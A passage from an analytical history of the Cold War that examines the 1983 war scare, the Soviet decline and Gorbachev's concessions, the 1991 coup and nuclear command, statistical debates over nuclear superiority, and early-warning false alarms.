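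A week after the Able Archer exercise, Reagan wrote in his diary that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them it had no such intention. He did not mention the exercise. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later gave a different account. He said Reagan had thought the Soviets were either faking their fear or paranoid in ways the United States could not let itself worry about. The diary is better evidence because Reagan wrote it at the time.

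Reagan also had reasons to seek better relations that were unrelated to Soviet fear. He was running for reelection, and he had met privately with the Soviet ambassador in February 1983 to explore better relations. In his January 1984 speech he said that the United States was in its strongest position in years to deal with the Soviet Union. The new missiles had begun to arrive in Europe, and he no longer thought his country was falling behind. Prospect theory would predict such an approach from a leader who had stopped seeing himself as the loser, but the KGB's model was based on the opposite assumption about a stronger United States.

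The war scare probably strengthened a change that was already under way. Reagan saw some of the most alarming evidence only in June 1984, five months after the speech, when the director of the CIA sent him a memorandum listing the Soviet military's precautions. He called it "really scary", according to the National Security Archive (2015).

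## 1985 to 1991: the Soviet Union declined and did not fight

Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. By the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had lost its allies in eastern Europe and then broken apart. In 1983 the fear of falling behind had helped put some Soviet forces on alert. After 1985 the country fell behind much faster, yet war with the United States became less likely. This period is the hardest to reconcile with the view that a losing power is likely to attack.

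### How bad the decline was, and who noticed

Soviet economic growth had been slowing since about 1960 and slowed more sharply in the mid-1970s. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000) report in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* that the growth rate halved between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one.

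These figures probably make the Soviet Union look stronger than it was. The CIA calculated that the Soviet economy peaked at 57 percent of the American one in 1970, and even some of the agency's own economists thought that was far too high. Soviet statistics counted goods that nobody could use. In 1985 the economy was stuck in slow growth according to the CIA's figures, but about to shrink according to those of the Russian economist G. I. Khanin.

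Estimates of the Soviet defense burden also vary. The CIA put it at 15 percent of the economy in 1980, and an estimate based on the number of defense workers comes to 20 percent. Oleg Baklanov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Communist Party, told Gorbachev the true figure was under 12 percent, but later conceded it might have been 15. Brooks and Wohlforth say the burden was at least four times the American one. The United States was spending 5 to 6 percent, so about three times seems closer.

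Soviet leaders noticed the decline early. Politburo transcripts from 1980 onward contain many worried remarks about the country's relative power, and in 1982 Brezhnev lectured his commanders about controlling costs. Gorbachev nevertheless began by planning higher military spending for 1986 to 1990 and approving an escalation in Afghanistan. He expected a program called "acceleration" to pay for both, but by 1988 it had clearly failed. The table uses Brooks and Wohlforth's figures.

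| | 1986 | 1987 | 1988 | 1989 | 1990 | 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (percent) | 4.1 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | −12 | −13 |
| Budget deficit (percent of GDP) | 2.4 | 6.2 | 8.8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| Internal debt (percent of GDP) | 20 | 22 | 36 | 43 | 55 | – |

Soviet output did not collapse until 1990, after Gorbachev had made his most important concessions. When he made them, the deficit was worsening and the economy had long been stagnant, but these problems left him more room to choose than the last two columns suggest.

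### Reykjavik and the treaty of 1987

Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting with Reagan, which took place in Reykjavik on October 11 and 12, 1986. A few days earlier he told the Politburo that without an agreement, "We will be drawn into an arms race that is beyond our strength." Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* describes how Gorbachev rejected a cautious negotiating plan by two diplomats and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff. Gorbachev mostly followed his adviser Anatoly Chernyaev instead, and offered to halve long-range weapons and remove all American and Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe.

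Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing to abolish nuclear weapons, but failed because Reagan wanted to keep testing his planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, outside the laboratory. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) recounts the argument. Reagan compared the shield to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and offered to share the technology. Gorbachev answered that the United States would not even share milking machines. One of his advisers, Georgy Arbatov, told the Americans that their proposal required "an exceptional level of trust".

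The shield posed no urgent danger. Gorbachev's scientists had told him the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply, and a Soviet background paper for the summit expected no full deployment in space until after 2010. But the same paper put Soviet research on space-based defenses four to five years behind, and Gorbachev saw the program as possible preparation for a first strike.

At first Gorbachev insisted that the Americans accept all his proposals or none. He dropped this demand in 1987, and that December he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had to destroy about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850. Akhromeyev told the American secretary of state, George Shultz, that the Soviets had made "such a lopsided deal" because their country was in trouble.

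The deal was less lopsided than it looks from the totals. It eliminated the Pershing II, which Soviet planners had believed could reach Moscow, while the Soviet missiles it eliminated could not reach most of the United States. Gorbachev gave up more weapons, but he also removed one of the main causes of the fear in 1983.

### Could the Soviet Union have kept competing?

Brooks and Wohlforth argue that decline made retreat by far the most likely policy. If they are right, we would expect officials who disliked Gorbachev's ideas to have seen the same economic limits and to have had no workable alternative. Much of the evidence fits. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, the defense minister, helped lead the coup against Gorbachev in 1991, but later said of the rivalry with NATO, "We simply lacked the power". Igor Belousov, who headed the commission for the arms industry, told colleagues that they needed a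 treaty on long-range weapons "like we need bread and water" and could accept a two-to-one disadvantage.

Changes in the world economy made the problem worse. Western companies were sharing research and spreading production across many countries, especially in electronics, computers and aerospace, which modern weapons depended on. The Soviet Union was shut out of this. In 1987 it made 51,000 personal computers, while the United States made almost 8.7 million. It could not easily catch up by giving the military more scientists, because, by Gorbachev's account, the military already took 20 billion of the 25 billion rubles spent on science.

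English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replies that this account neglects the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. English doubts statements like Yazov's, because Yazov owed his job to Gorbachev and had reason to go along with him. He also points to General Makhmut Gareev, a deputy chief of the General Staff, who said that he and his superior had favored a different course under Brezhnev. Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research*, answer that this plan was a retreat too, since Gareev wanted to drop poor client states, shrink the army, and keep fewer troops in eastern Europe. But Gareev also wanted a crash program in microelectronics, on the scale of the 1950s effort to build hydrogen bombs and missiles.

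Brooks and Wohlforth are probably right that the Soviet Union could not have afforded this program and still kept up with the United States. But a government can stay hostile without keeping up. North Korea has carried a very heavy military burden for decades with a far poorer economy. Soviet leaders had to spend less on the rivalry, but they could have continued it.

According to America's *Rethinking New Thinking*, a review of English's book, English traces Gorbachev's foreign policy to reformers who had worked in Soviet research institutes since the 1950s and 1960s. If ideas mattered independently of the need to save money, Gorbachev should also have made changes that saved none. He introduced competitive elections, and in March 1990 he persuaded the legislature to end the Communist Party's monopoly on power, although neither step saved money and both weakened his own control.

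The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. English accepts that economic necessity was Gorbachev's best argument with skeptical colleagues. Brooks and Wohlforth say they are estimating probabilities and accept that ideas played some part. The economy best explains why Gorbachev's skeptical colleagues let him retreat, and his convictions help explain how far he went.

### The troops that stayed in their barracks

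In 1989 communist governments fell in Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania. The Soviet Union had more than 300,000 troops in East Germany alone, and Gorbachev did not use them. The economic explanation fits this decision less well than it fits arms control. Firing on crowds would have cost little money at first, as the Chinese government had shown in Beijing that June. Western sanctions and continued subsidies to governments that could not support themselves would have cost more later.

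Brooks and Wohlforth point out that Soviet leaders had already ruled out invading Poland in 1980 and 1981. A KGB veteran recalled Andropov saying that the country's "quota" of interventions abroad was exhausted. But Poland's own government imposed martial law in December 1981, so Soviet leaders did not have to choose between invading Poland and losing it until Gorbachev was in power, and he let it go.

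Gorbachev had not planned to lose eastern Europe. Brooks and Wohlforth think he would happily have kept it if its citizens had not organized against their governments. *Disparaging Gorbachev, Distorting Perestroika* (English, 2022) emphasizes his repeated warnings to eastern European leaders that they must reform and that Moscow would not rescue them. Both accounts can be true. Gorbachev hoped for reformed communist allies, but when voters and crowds rejected communism, he was unwilling to kill people to save it.

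### Nuclear weapons and a safe homeland

Stalin had wanted eastern Europe partly as a buffer against another invasion, but a country with thousands of nuclear missiles has less need of a buffer. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, argues that any full explanation of the outcome must give nuclear weapons a central place. This view implies that Soviet leaders would have been willing to give up territory and troops but not the ability to retaliate.

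The record partly fits the idea that Gorbachev relied on nuclear weapons to make retreat safe. Two days after Reykjavik, he told the Politburo that Soviet retaliation must remain inevitable and that defense allocations should not be touched, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). In December 1988 he announced a cut of half a million troops, which left the long-range missiles alone. But in January 1986 he had proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000, which would be odd if he was relying on them.

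The Soviet Union also had a large nuclear arsenal in 1983, when its leaders were frightened, so the arsenal cannot explain why Soviet policy changed. It probably helps explain why so few generals resisted the change. Brooks and Wohlforth say in a footnote that the arsenal provided "a margin of safety" that made retreat easier to accept. This point deserves more than a footnote, because without nuclear weapons, losing the buffer could have seemed to invite invasion.

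### Concessions that came before reassurance

Soviet concessions in 1986 did not follow friendly American behavior, which they should have done if American reassurance made retreat possible. On October 22, after the United States expelled Soviet diplomats, Gorbachev called the expulsion a "new hostile action", according to minutes published as the Bukovsky Archive's *Expulsion of Soviet diplomats from the USA and planned Soviet retaliation* (2016). Eight days later he told the Politburo he was ready to allow some testing of the American missile shield outside the laboratory, though not in space.

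Copeland puts more weight on trade. Responsible Statecraft summarizes his work as arguing that great powers turn to hardline policies when they expect to lose access to vital markets, and that lifting American sanctions was crucial in helping Gorbachev end the Cold War. Gorbachev did want western technology and capital, but Brooks and Wohlforth note that he began major unilateral cuts without a firm promise of either.

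Reassurance mattered more from 1989. President George Bush avoided celebrating when the Berlin Wall opened, which made it harder for Gorbachev's opponents to present the loss as a humiliation. In 1990 Gorbachev accepted a united Germany inside NATO. English says western leaders had promised him that the alliance would not expand eastward. Others dispute that this was a binding promise, and the treaty on German unification contained no general commitment against expansion. Still, what western leaders told him in private probably made it easier for him to accept a united Germany in NATO.

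### Three days without a president

Decline also created dangers. By 1991 several Soviet republics wanted independence, and Gorbachev had negotiated a treaty that would give the republics much more power. On August 18, two days before the planned signing, a group that included Yazov and the head of the KGB, Vladimir Kryuchkov, put him under house arrest at his vacation home in Crimea.

Officers with the "nuclear briefcase", a portable terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons, were staying about a hundred meters from Gorbachev's house. Tsypkin (2004), in *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"*, translates testimony that prosecutors collected:

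1. At 4:32 p.m. the officers lost all their normal communications. General Valentin Varennikov, one of the plotters, told their commander that this was how it should be.
2. The next morning a duty officer in Moscow blamed a rock slide. Colonel Viktor Boldyrev, who ran the unit responsible for the briefcase, had heard about the coup on the radio and understood what kind of rock slide it was.
3. By 2 p.m. the officers had left Gorbachev's compound with the terminal. They flew it to Moscow that evening with its memory erased.

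Yazov and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had the other two briefcases. Tsypkin writes that operators in Moscow deactivated both, and that the heads of the rocket forces, navy and air force reportedly agreed to block any orders from the plotters. Tsypkin counts Moiseyev among the coup's supporters, but the Los Angeles Times (1991) ran a correction after making the same claim. According to The Moscow Times, Moiseyev said he had changed the codes while Gorbachev was cut off.

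These safeguards made it very unlikely that the plotters could have launched an attack, but it was less clear who would have responded to a warning of an American attack. Boldyrev testified that the command system could not work without the president's terminal, while the head of the Soviet military-industrial commission said that the General Staff could order retaliation without the president. If the commission's head was right, a false alarm on August 19 could have left generals whose minister had just joined a coup to decide whether to retaliate. The risk was lower because few of them would have expected an American attack in 1991.

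The short-range weapons were probably the greater worry. In the Los Angeles Times article *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* (1991), the Soviet nuclear expert Gennady Pavlov says the country's 15,000 short-range weapons had fewer locks than its long-range missiles and were easier to move. That autumn Bush and Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw most such weapons from service. By the middle of 1992, Russia had collected the Soviet short-range weapons from the other former republics.

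### Would another leader have fought?

Soviet restraint is weak evidence against the theory that a strong state may attack before it declines. Copeland's theory is about dominant military powers, and the Soviet Union was never one. In the preventive-war model, a state with no better than an even chance of winning never attacks, however steep its decline. The Soviet Union had no realistic chance of disarming the United States, and Gorbachev did not expect the Americans to dictate terms to a weaker Soviet Union that could still retaliate.

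The case is stronger evidence against the KGB's view that a low enough score against the United States would call for a preemptive attack. The Soviet score was 45 in 1984, and the danger line was 40. Unless the KGB changed its method, the economic collapse of 1990 and 1991 must have pushed the score well below that line, yet nobody is known to have proposed an attack.

Prospect theory explains this period somewhat better, since Gorbachev did gamble as his losses mounted. He made unilateral military cuts, hoping the West would reciprocate, and loosened political control, hoping reform would save the union. The coup plotters also gambled when they sent tanks into Moscow. But because the theory fits both disarmament and a coup, it is little help in predicting when a losing government will start a war.

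English calls it "certain" that far more people would have died if anyone else had led the country. He estimates that perhaps 2,000 people died in the Soviet breakup, compared with 500,000 in Algeria's war of independence from France. "Certain" is too strong, because the August 1991 coup plotters gave up after three days, during which three people died in Moscow. But local commanders and hard-liners had already used troops in Lithuania and Latvia in January 1991, killing about twenty people, and Gorbachev pulled the forces back, which a harsher leader might not have done.

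Suri (2024) argues in *Explaining the End of the Cold War* that any persuasive explanation needs both leaders and larger economic and social forces. Both also seem necessary for judging what would have happened without Gorbachev. Another leader would probably have cut military spending, because even Gorbachev's conservative rivals wanted to, but might have kept control of eastern Europe by force for some years. The main danger would then have been a civil war in a country with roughly 30,000 nuclear warheads, rather than a deliberate attack on the United States.

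## Comparing the episodes, and what the statistics add

The Soviet decline after 1985 was the steepest of the Cold War, and it was mostly peaceful. The Cuban crisis, the most dangerous, began when the Soviet Union was far behind but building missiles quickly. Any rule that links danger to a side's standing has to explain both. The table compares all six episodes. The entries in its last column are judgments based on the evidence, and historians would dispute some of them, especially the one for 1983.

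| Episode | Who appeared ahead | Who was ahead | Which way the balance was moving | Riskiest step | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1954 | United States | United States | Toward the Soviet Union, from a very low level | The American advance toward China in 1950 | High in the winter of 1950–51 |
| 1957–1961 | Soviet Union, until 1961 | United States | Toward the United States, though most people thought the reverse | Khrushchev's deadlines for Berlin | High in mid-1961 |
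| 1962 | United States | United States | Toward the United States in missiles | Sending Soviet missiles to Cuba in secret | Highest of the Cold War |
| 1969–1979 | Neither, then the Soviet Union | Neither | Toward the Soviet Union | Brezhnev's threat and the American alert in 1973 | Low, except for a few days in 1973 |
| 1983 | Each side thought the other was gaining | Neither in weapons, the United States in wealth | Toward the United States | The Soviet alert during Able Archer | Disputed, probably moderate |
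| 1985–1991 | United States | United States | Rapidly toward the United States | The coup of August 1991 | Low |

### Who took the risk

An episode supports the boldness hypothesis only if the side that felt ahead made the dangerous move. The American advance toward the Chinese border is the clearest example, though it followed a battlefield victory and had little to do with the atomic stockpile. Khrushchev's deadlines count only if appearing to be ahead is enough, because he knew he was behind. The 1962 crisis counts if the riskiest step was the stronger side's threat to attack Cuba over missiles that Kennedy thought barely changed the military threat, but not if it was the weaker side's decision to send them. Of the six episodes, one supports the hypothesis on a strict reading and three do on a generous one.

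Copeland's narrow version of the decline hypothesis applies to a dominant state that foresees a steep fall. Only the United States in the first episode fits, and neither president chose war. The broad version, from prospect theory, applies to anyone who takes risks to avoid a loss. It fits Khrushchev in 1962 and Brezhnev in 1973, when an ally was losing a war. But the Soviet Union suffered its greatest losses between 1989 and 1991, and it did not respond by threatening the United States.

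The Soviet Union counts as a declining power in 1962 only if its strength is measured relative to the United States. It had gone from about four ICBM launchers to about forty in little more than a year, but the United States was adding missiles faster, so the gap between them was growing.

The disputed-balance hypothesis fits more of the episodes than the other hypotheses do. Stalin and Truman drew opposite conclusions from the events of 1949, and in 1983 each side thought the other was gaining. Relations were better in the early 1970s and the late 1980s, when the two governments largely agreed about where they stood. However, there was some disagreement about power in every year of the Cold War, so one can be found to match any crisis. The hypothesis is also weakest for the worst crisis, in October 1962. By then both governments knew that the United States had far more nuclear weapons, but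 they disagreed about what this entitled it to do, such as keeping missiles in Turkey while forbidding them in Cuba. Wohlforth's version of the hypothesis covers such disagreements, but a simpler version in which governments misread the numbers does not.

Several of the worst near-launches happened on a single day, October 27, 1962, which would be a strange coincidence if accidents had nothing to do with politics.

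### Fifty-two observations from twenty crises

Political scientists have tried to avoid relying on this kind of argument by analyzing many crises together. Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, examined 52 observations of states in nuclear crises and found that the state with more nuclear weapons was more likely to win. The result held after he allowed for conventional strength and for how states select themselves into crises. He also found some evidence that the side with more at stake does better.

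The explanation starts from brinkmanship. If both sides can retaliate, a threat of deliberate nuclear attack is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. But a government can make an uncontrolled war more likely, for example by stopping the other side's ships or putting bombers on alert. Each side keeps raising the risk until one finds it too high and gives way. Kroenig expects the state with the larger arsenal to hold out longer, because it would lose less in a nuclear war.

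His data on outcomes come mostly from the International Crisis Behavior project, or ICB, a database that records whether each participant in a crisis achieved its goals. It contains only 20 nuclear crises. Some involved more than two nuclear powers, which gave 26 pairs of states, and each pair appears twice, once from each side.

The table gives the results for eight of the superpower crises, as listed from the ICB data by Sechser and Fuhrmann, two political scientists who disagree with Kroenig.

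| Crisis | Who won | Did the winner have more warheads? |
|---|---|---|
| Korean War, 1950 | Neither | – |
| Berlin deadline, 1958 | Neither | – |
| Berlin Wall, 1961 | Soviet Union | No |
| Cuba, 1962 | United States | Yes |
| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | United States | Yes |
| Angola, 1975 | Soviet Union | No |
| Afghanistan, 1979 | Soviet Union | Yes |
| Able Archer, 1983 | Neither | – |

The side with more warheads won three of these episodes and lost two. The Soviet stockpile overtook the American one between 1975 and 1979, so Angola in 1975 counts against Kroenig's theory and Afghanistan in 1979 counts for it. But the superpowers were at rough parity in both years, and it is hard to see how a few thousand extra warheads affected either result.

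### The dispute over coding

Unlike Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether nuclear weapons help compellent threats, or demands for change backed by force, succeed. In their set of more than 200 such threats, nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and states without nuclear weapons more than 30 percent. They give two reasons to expect nuclear threats to work badly. Nuclear weapons are of little use for taking territory, since they ruin it. And a state that used them to gain something it had long lived without would suffer enormous consequences, so few opponents would believe the threat.

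The three scholars then argued about each other's data on a political science blog, the Duck of Minerva. Kroenig (2013) pointed out that weaker states seemed to be better at coercion than stronger ones in some of Sechser and Fuhrmann's tests, and he took this as a sign that the dataset was faulty. They replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority, Part III* (2013) that scholars should judge data by how it was collected, not by whether the results are surprising. They added that a weak state has good reasons to resist a strong one, including concern for its reputation. A strange result is a fair reason to check a dataset, but Kroenig did not identify a coding error that would explain this one.

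Nuclear powers may make harder demands, so the gap between 20 and 30 percent does not show that nuclear weapons make threats less effective. The gap also comes from comparing states with nuclear weapons to states without them, whereas Kroenig compared larger arsenals with smaller ones, so both findings could be true.

Sechser and Fuhrmann had a weaker argument when they compared Kroenig's result to a coin flip because the superior side won only 10 of the 20 crises. Kroenig replied in *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013) that many crises have no winner. By his count, superior states achieved their goals 53 percent of the time and inferior ones only 15 percent. If we count each crisis once, at least one superior state succeeded in 55 percent of them and at least one inferior state in 20 percent, which is 11 crises against 4. (The eleventh is the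 Chinese-Soviet border conflict of 1969, which Kroenig changed from a stalemate to a Soviet victory.)

Their objection about allies is more serious. Because Kroenig compares states in pairs, the Soviet Union counts as superior to Britain and France in 1961, even though the United States was bound to defend both. The Berlin Wall crisis, which the United States lost according to the ICB, therefore produces four observations in favor of the theory. When Sechser and Fuhrmann counted allies' arsenals together, the effect of superiority disappeared. Kroenig answered that allies do not always act together, as when the United States pressed Britain and France to withdraw from Egypt during the Suez crisis of 1956. He preferred to leave out states with a nuclear-armed protector, and said his findings held when he did.

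It is not even clear that the Soviet Union won in 1961. Khrushchev got his wall, but western troops stayed in Berlin.

### What survives correction

The Harvard researchers Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev reran Kroenig's analysis in a 2013 draft paper, *Survivability not Superiority*. Each pair of opposing states contributes two observations, which are closely linked because if one state wins, the other usually does not. Kroenig had adjusted for this, but the variable he used identified only 17 pairs instead of 26. Correcting this error increased the uncertainty of his estimate by about 43 percent.

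The p-value shows the effect on his main result most clearly. It is the chance of finding a pattern at least this strong if superiority made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

- In Kroenig's original analysis it was 0.003.
- With the pairs correctly identified, it was 0.039.
- With an adjustment better suited to so few pairs, it was 0.072.

A value of 0.072 means the evidence for superiority is much weaker than Kroenig said, though it does not show that superiority is useless. After these corrections, the result also no longer held when Britain and France were removed, which was the test he had cited against Sechser and Fuhrmann.

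Higgins and colleagues next questioned some of the coding. They would drop France from the 1961 crisis because it had no usable nuclear weapons, and drop the Congo crisis of 1964, in which the United States mainly flew Belgian paratroopers in to rescue hostages. They would also count Korea as a Soviet victory. They say this was the ICB's original coding, although Sechser and Fuhrmann list it with no winner. The result misses even a looser threshold of 0.10 if a reader gives the full set of changes at least about a 5 percent chance of being right.

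They also found that the state with more nuclear weapons almost always had stronger conventional forces, another problem that more careful coding could not fix. The only exceptions were the superpowers' disputes over Angola and Afghanistan, which are too few for the data to show which advantage mattered.

Higgins and colleagues did find that states with a second-strike capability won more often in nearly every version of the analysis. This would suggest that a state needs weapons that can survive an attack more than it needs a larger arsenal. But Higgins and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this finding, because it comes from the same 20 crises.

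The Carnegie Endowment's *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior* (2023), which reports joint work with the researcher Abby Fanlo, examines how large a nuclear lead must be to matter. Superior states do better if superiority means having even one more warhead, but the advantage disappears in crises where one side had at least twice as many. Where the ratio was at least eighteen to one, the weaker state deterred its opponent 82 percent of the time, and at fifty to one the stronger state always failed. The suggested reason is that a much weaker state may be fighting for survival and so shows more resolve. But the most extreme figures are based on very few crises. The Korean War is the only one between the superpowers with a ratio above fifty to one, and many historians would call it a draw.

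### Winning a crisis and avoiding a war

None of these studies measures danger. The ICB data count the Cuban missile crisis as an American win, along with a little-remembered 1970 dispute over a Soviet submarine base at Cienfuegos, Cuba. They list both Able Archer and Khrushchev's first Berlin deadline as having no winner, though it is hard to say what winning would have meant in Able Archer.

Superiority could help a state win crises and still raise, lower or barely change the chance of war. In the earlier example about Cuba, the Americans would tolerate a 2 percent risk of war and the Soviets 1 percent. If each day of confrontation added half a percentage point, the Soviets would give way after two days, when the risk had reached 1 percent. If the two sides were equal and both tolerated 2 percent, the crisis would last four days and the risk would reach 2 percent. American superiority would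 therefore make the crisis half as dangerous. But if it also caused twice as many crises, either because the Americans pushed harder or because the Soviets kept trying to catch up, the total risk would be about the same as if the sides were equal.

So it matters a great deal who starts crises. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh 2023) used new data on long-range nuclear forces and found that a superior arsenal did not make a nuclear-armed opponent less likely to start one. Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba fits that result. An analysis published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, examined whether having nuclear weapons at all makes governments bolder. It found that nuclear-armed states were no more likely, on average, to start military disputes. Neither finding supports the boldness hypothesis, but an average can hide a few reckless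 decisions, any one of which could start a nuclear war.

*On Nuclear Superiority and National Security* (Debs 2026) uses a mathematical model to analyze bargaining and the risk of war together. More nuclear capability clearly improves a state's security only under narrow conditions. If the added capability makes striking first more attractive, or if the nuclear stalemate is fragile, the state may get better terms in peacetime, but only by raising the risk of disaster. Kaysen's 1961 plan for a first strike, which depended on the American lead, shows how this could happen.

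### Crises of different kinds

The studies may disagree partly because they combine crises that have little in common. The political scientists Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald sort nuclear crises by whether either side has a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. *Threading the Needle*, a November 2025 study in the Texas National Security Review, cites their argument that conventional strength matters more when leaders can control escalation.

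| Type of crisis | Strong reason to go first? | Can leaders control it? | Does nuclear superiority help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability-instability | No | Yes | No |
| Staircase | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |
| Brinkmanship | No | No | Only if it makes a side more willing to take risks |
| Firestorm | Yes | No | Yes |

Bell and Macdonald call Cuba a brinkmanship crisis because Kennedy did not believe that a first strike would spare the United States, and neither he nor Khrushchev fully controlled his own forces. Their example of a staircase crisis is the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan threatened to use nuclear weapons first but India kept its troops on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir. A real confrontation in 1983 might have come close to a firestorm crisis, because so much of the Soviet arsenal was vulnerable to a surprise attack. Bell and Macdonald expect stability-instability crises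 to be the most common type in datasets, because they are the safest to enter. If so, an average over all crises would be a poor guide to the rare ones that could have ended in nuclear war.

*Threading the Needle* identifies 13 cases in which one nuclear power threatened to win a limited victory over another with conventional forces. Five of the threats worked. The threats succeeded when the state making them could win without crossing limits that might bring escalation, and also had a strong second-strike capability. India met both conditions at Kargil, and Pakistan withdrew. Two years later the nuclear balance was much the same, but India had no quick, limited operation available, and most of its demands failed. Nuclear superiority alone cannot explain the difference.

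The study applies the same reasoning to Berlin and Cuba. Soviet forces could easily have taken West Berlin, but the Soviet Union had a weak second-strike capability, so an American threat to escalate was credible. In April 1961 Khrushchev told an American columnist that no Western leader would be stupid enough to start a war over the city. On August 3, after Kennedy had promised to defend it, Khrushchev told the leaders of his allies that with the United States "anything is possible". This is some of the best evidence that the American nuclear lead had an effect, in this case by helping the defending side.

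Caution is needed here too, because someone had to decide which military options were limited enough, and that is hard to do without being influenced by how each crisis ended. The study calls the American plan to attack Cuba "somewhat limited". The threat of an attack helped the United States to win, but with Soviet warheads already on the island, carrying it out might have started a nuclear war.

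### The false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On November 9, 1979, screens at the Pentagon, Strategic Air Command and NORAD, the American and Canadian air defense command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews went on higher alert, about ten fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane left without the president. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and within about six minutes they concluded there was no attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

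The alarm of June 3, 1980, began in the middle of the night. The missile counts on the screens kept changing and contradicted each other, but bomber crews still started their engines. NORAD's equipment constantly sent out test messages with zeros in place of the number of missiles, and a faulty 46-cent computer chip was turning some of the zeros into twos. The chip caused another alarm three days later. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, recalled an aide waking him at about three in the morning to report first more than 200 missiles and then 2,200. He was about to call the president when the aide told him it was a mistake. His story fits this alarm better than the 1979 one, where some accounts place it, because the 1979 alarm came during the day.

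These cases support the accident hypothesis, because neither a misplaced simulation nor a bad chip had anything to do with who was ahead. Such errors were not rare. A Senate inquiry found that in the 18 months to June 1980, officers had to evaluate 147 signals that might have meant an attack.

Tension made little visible difference to how officers handled the two alarms. Relations were much worse in June 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, yet officers again looked for confirmation from other sensors and found none. A well-designed procedure can keep people from acting on what they expect to see, at least when they have time to follow it.

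An alarm at the end of the Cuban crisis is a better comparison. On the morning of October 28, 1962, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. They had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they confused the two. The technical mistake was much like the one in 1979, but in 1962 there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, American bombers were ready for war, and the reported missile would have landed within minutes. NORAD knew that the report was false only when nothing exploded near Tampa. It helped that the report was of a single missile, because a nuclear war was unlikely to begin that way. A simulation of a large attack, like the one in 1979, would have been much harder to wait out that morning.

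Tension could also make one side's false alarm dangerous to the other. Soviet intelligence could have seen the American planes take off in November 1979, and Brezhnev wrote to Carter to complain about the error. The same takeoffs during Able Archer would have been far more alarming. Tension probably affected what people would have done if the mistake had taken longer to find, though it does not explain why the machines failed. Petrov's 1983 alarm is a partial exception, since he dismissed it during one of the tensest months of the Cold War.

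### How much twenty crises can show

Leaders choose which crises to enter, and this can hide the effect of superiority. Imagine ten weaker states that each want something from a stronger one. Eight expect to lose and never start a crisis. The other two care enough to take the risk, and both win. A researcher who studied only the two crises would conclude that superiority was useless, although it had prevented eight. Suh's finding suggests that superiority does not deter many challenges in this way. Kroenig tried to correct for the problem, but nobody has a reliable list of the crises that did not happen.

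Counting warheads may also be the wrong way to measure who was ahead. *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It* criticizes the statistical studies for assuming that warhead counts are a good measure and that governments know the true balance. By warhead count, for example, the United States was superior in 1958, but many American officials believed in the missile gap. Preble and Ruiz also object to treating crises as interchangeable data points, because so much depended on particular leaders and on chance. This objection goes too far, since their own conclusions also depend on comparing crises. But with only 20 cases, one unusual leader can change the result.

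The biggest limit of the statistics is that no crisis led to a nuclear war. Twenty crises without one rule out only very high levels of danger, because even an average risk of about 14 percent per crisis would leave a one in twenty chance of getting through them all. Researchers also have no nuclear war to compare with these crises, so they can estimate what helps a state to win but can't directly estimate what makes a nuclear war more likely.

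## Did anyone win the Cold War?

A month after the Soviet Union dissolved, President George H. W. Bush said in his *Address Before a Joint Session of the Congress on the State of the Union* (1992) that "by the grace of God, America won the cold war." He thanked the soldiers who had fought in Korea and Vietnam and the taxpayers who had paid for the weapons. That October, George Kennan, the retired diplomat who in the 1940s had proposed containing the Soviet Union, responded in the New York Times to Republicans who credited Ronald Reagan with the victory. "Nobody — no country, no party, no person — 'won' the cold war," he wrote in the article, which The American Conservative's *Post-Cold War Triumphalism and Kennan's Warning* quotes at length.

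Both men knew the same facts, so they must have meant different things by winning. A claim of victory needs known players, a measure of success, an end date, and an outcome that lasts. A football match has all of these, but for the Cold War people have to choose some of them themselves, and their answers depend on what they choose.

### The players

The United States and the Soviet Union were the main rivals throughout, but other countries changed sides. China began as a Soviet ally and became a de facto American partner. The historian Odd Arne Westad writes in *The Mess We're In* that this partnership benefited China enormously in the 1970s and 1980s, though the communist rule that came with the Cold War had already killed millions of Chinese. Poland belonged to the losing alliance, but most Poles had never chosen it and gained their independence when it collapsed.

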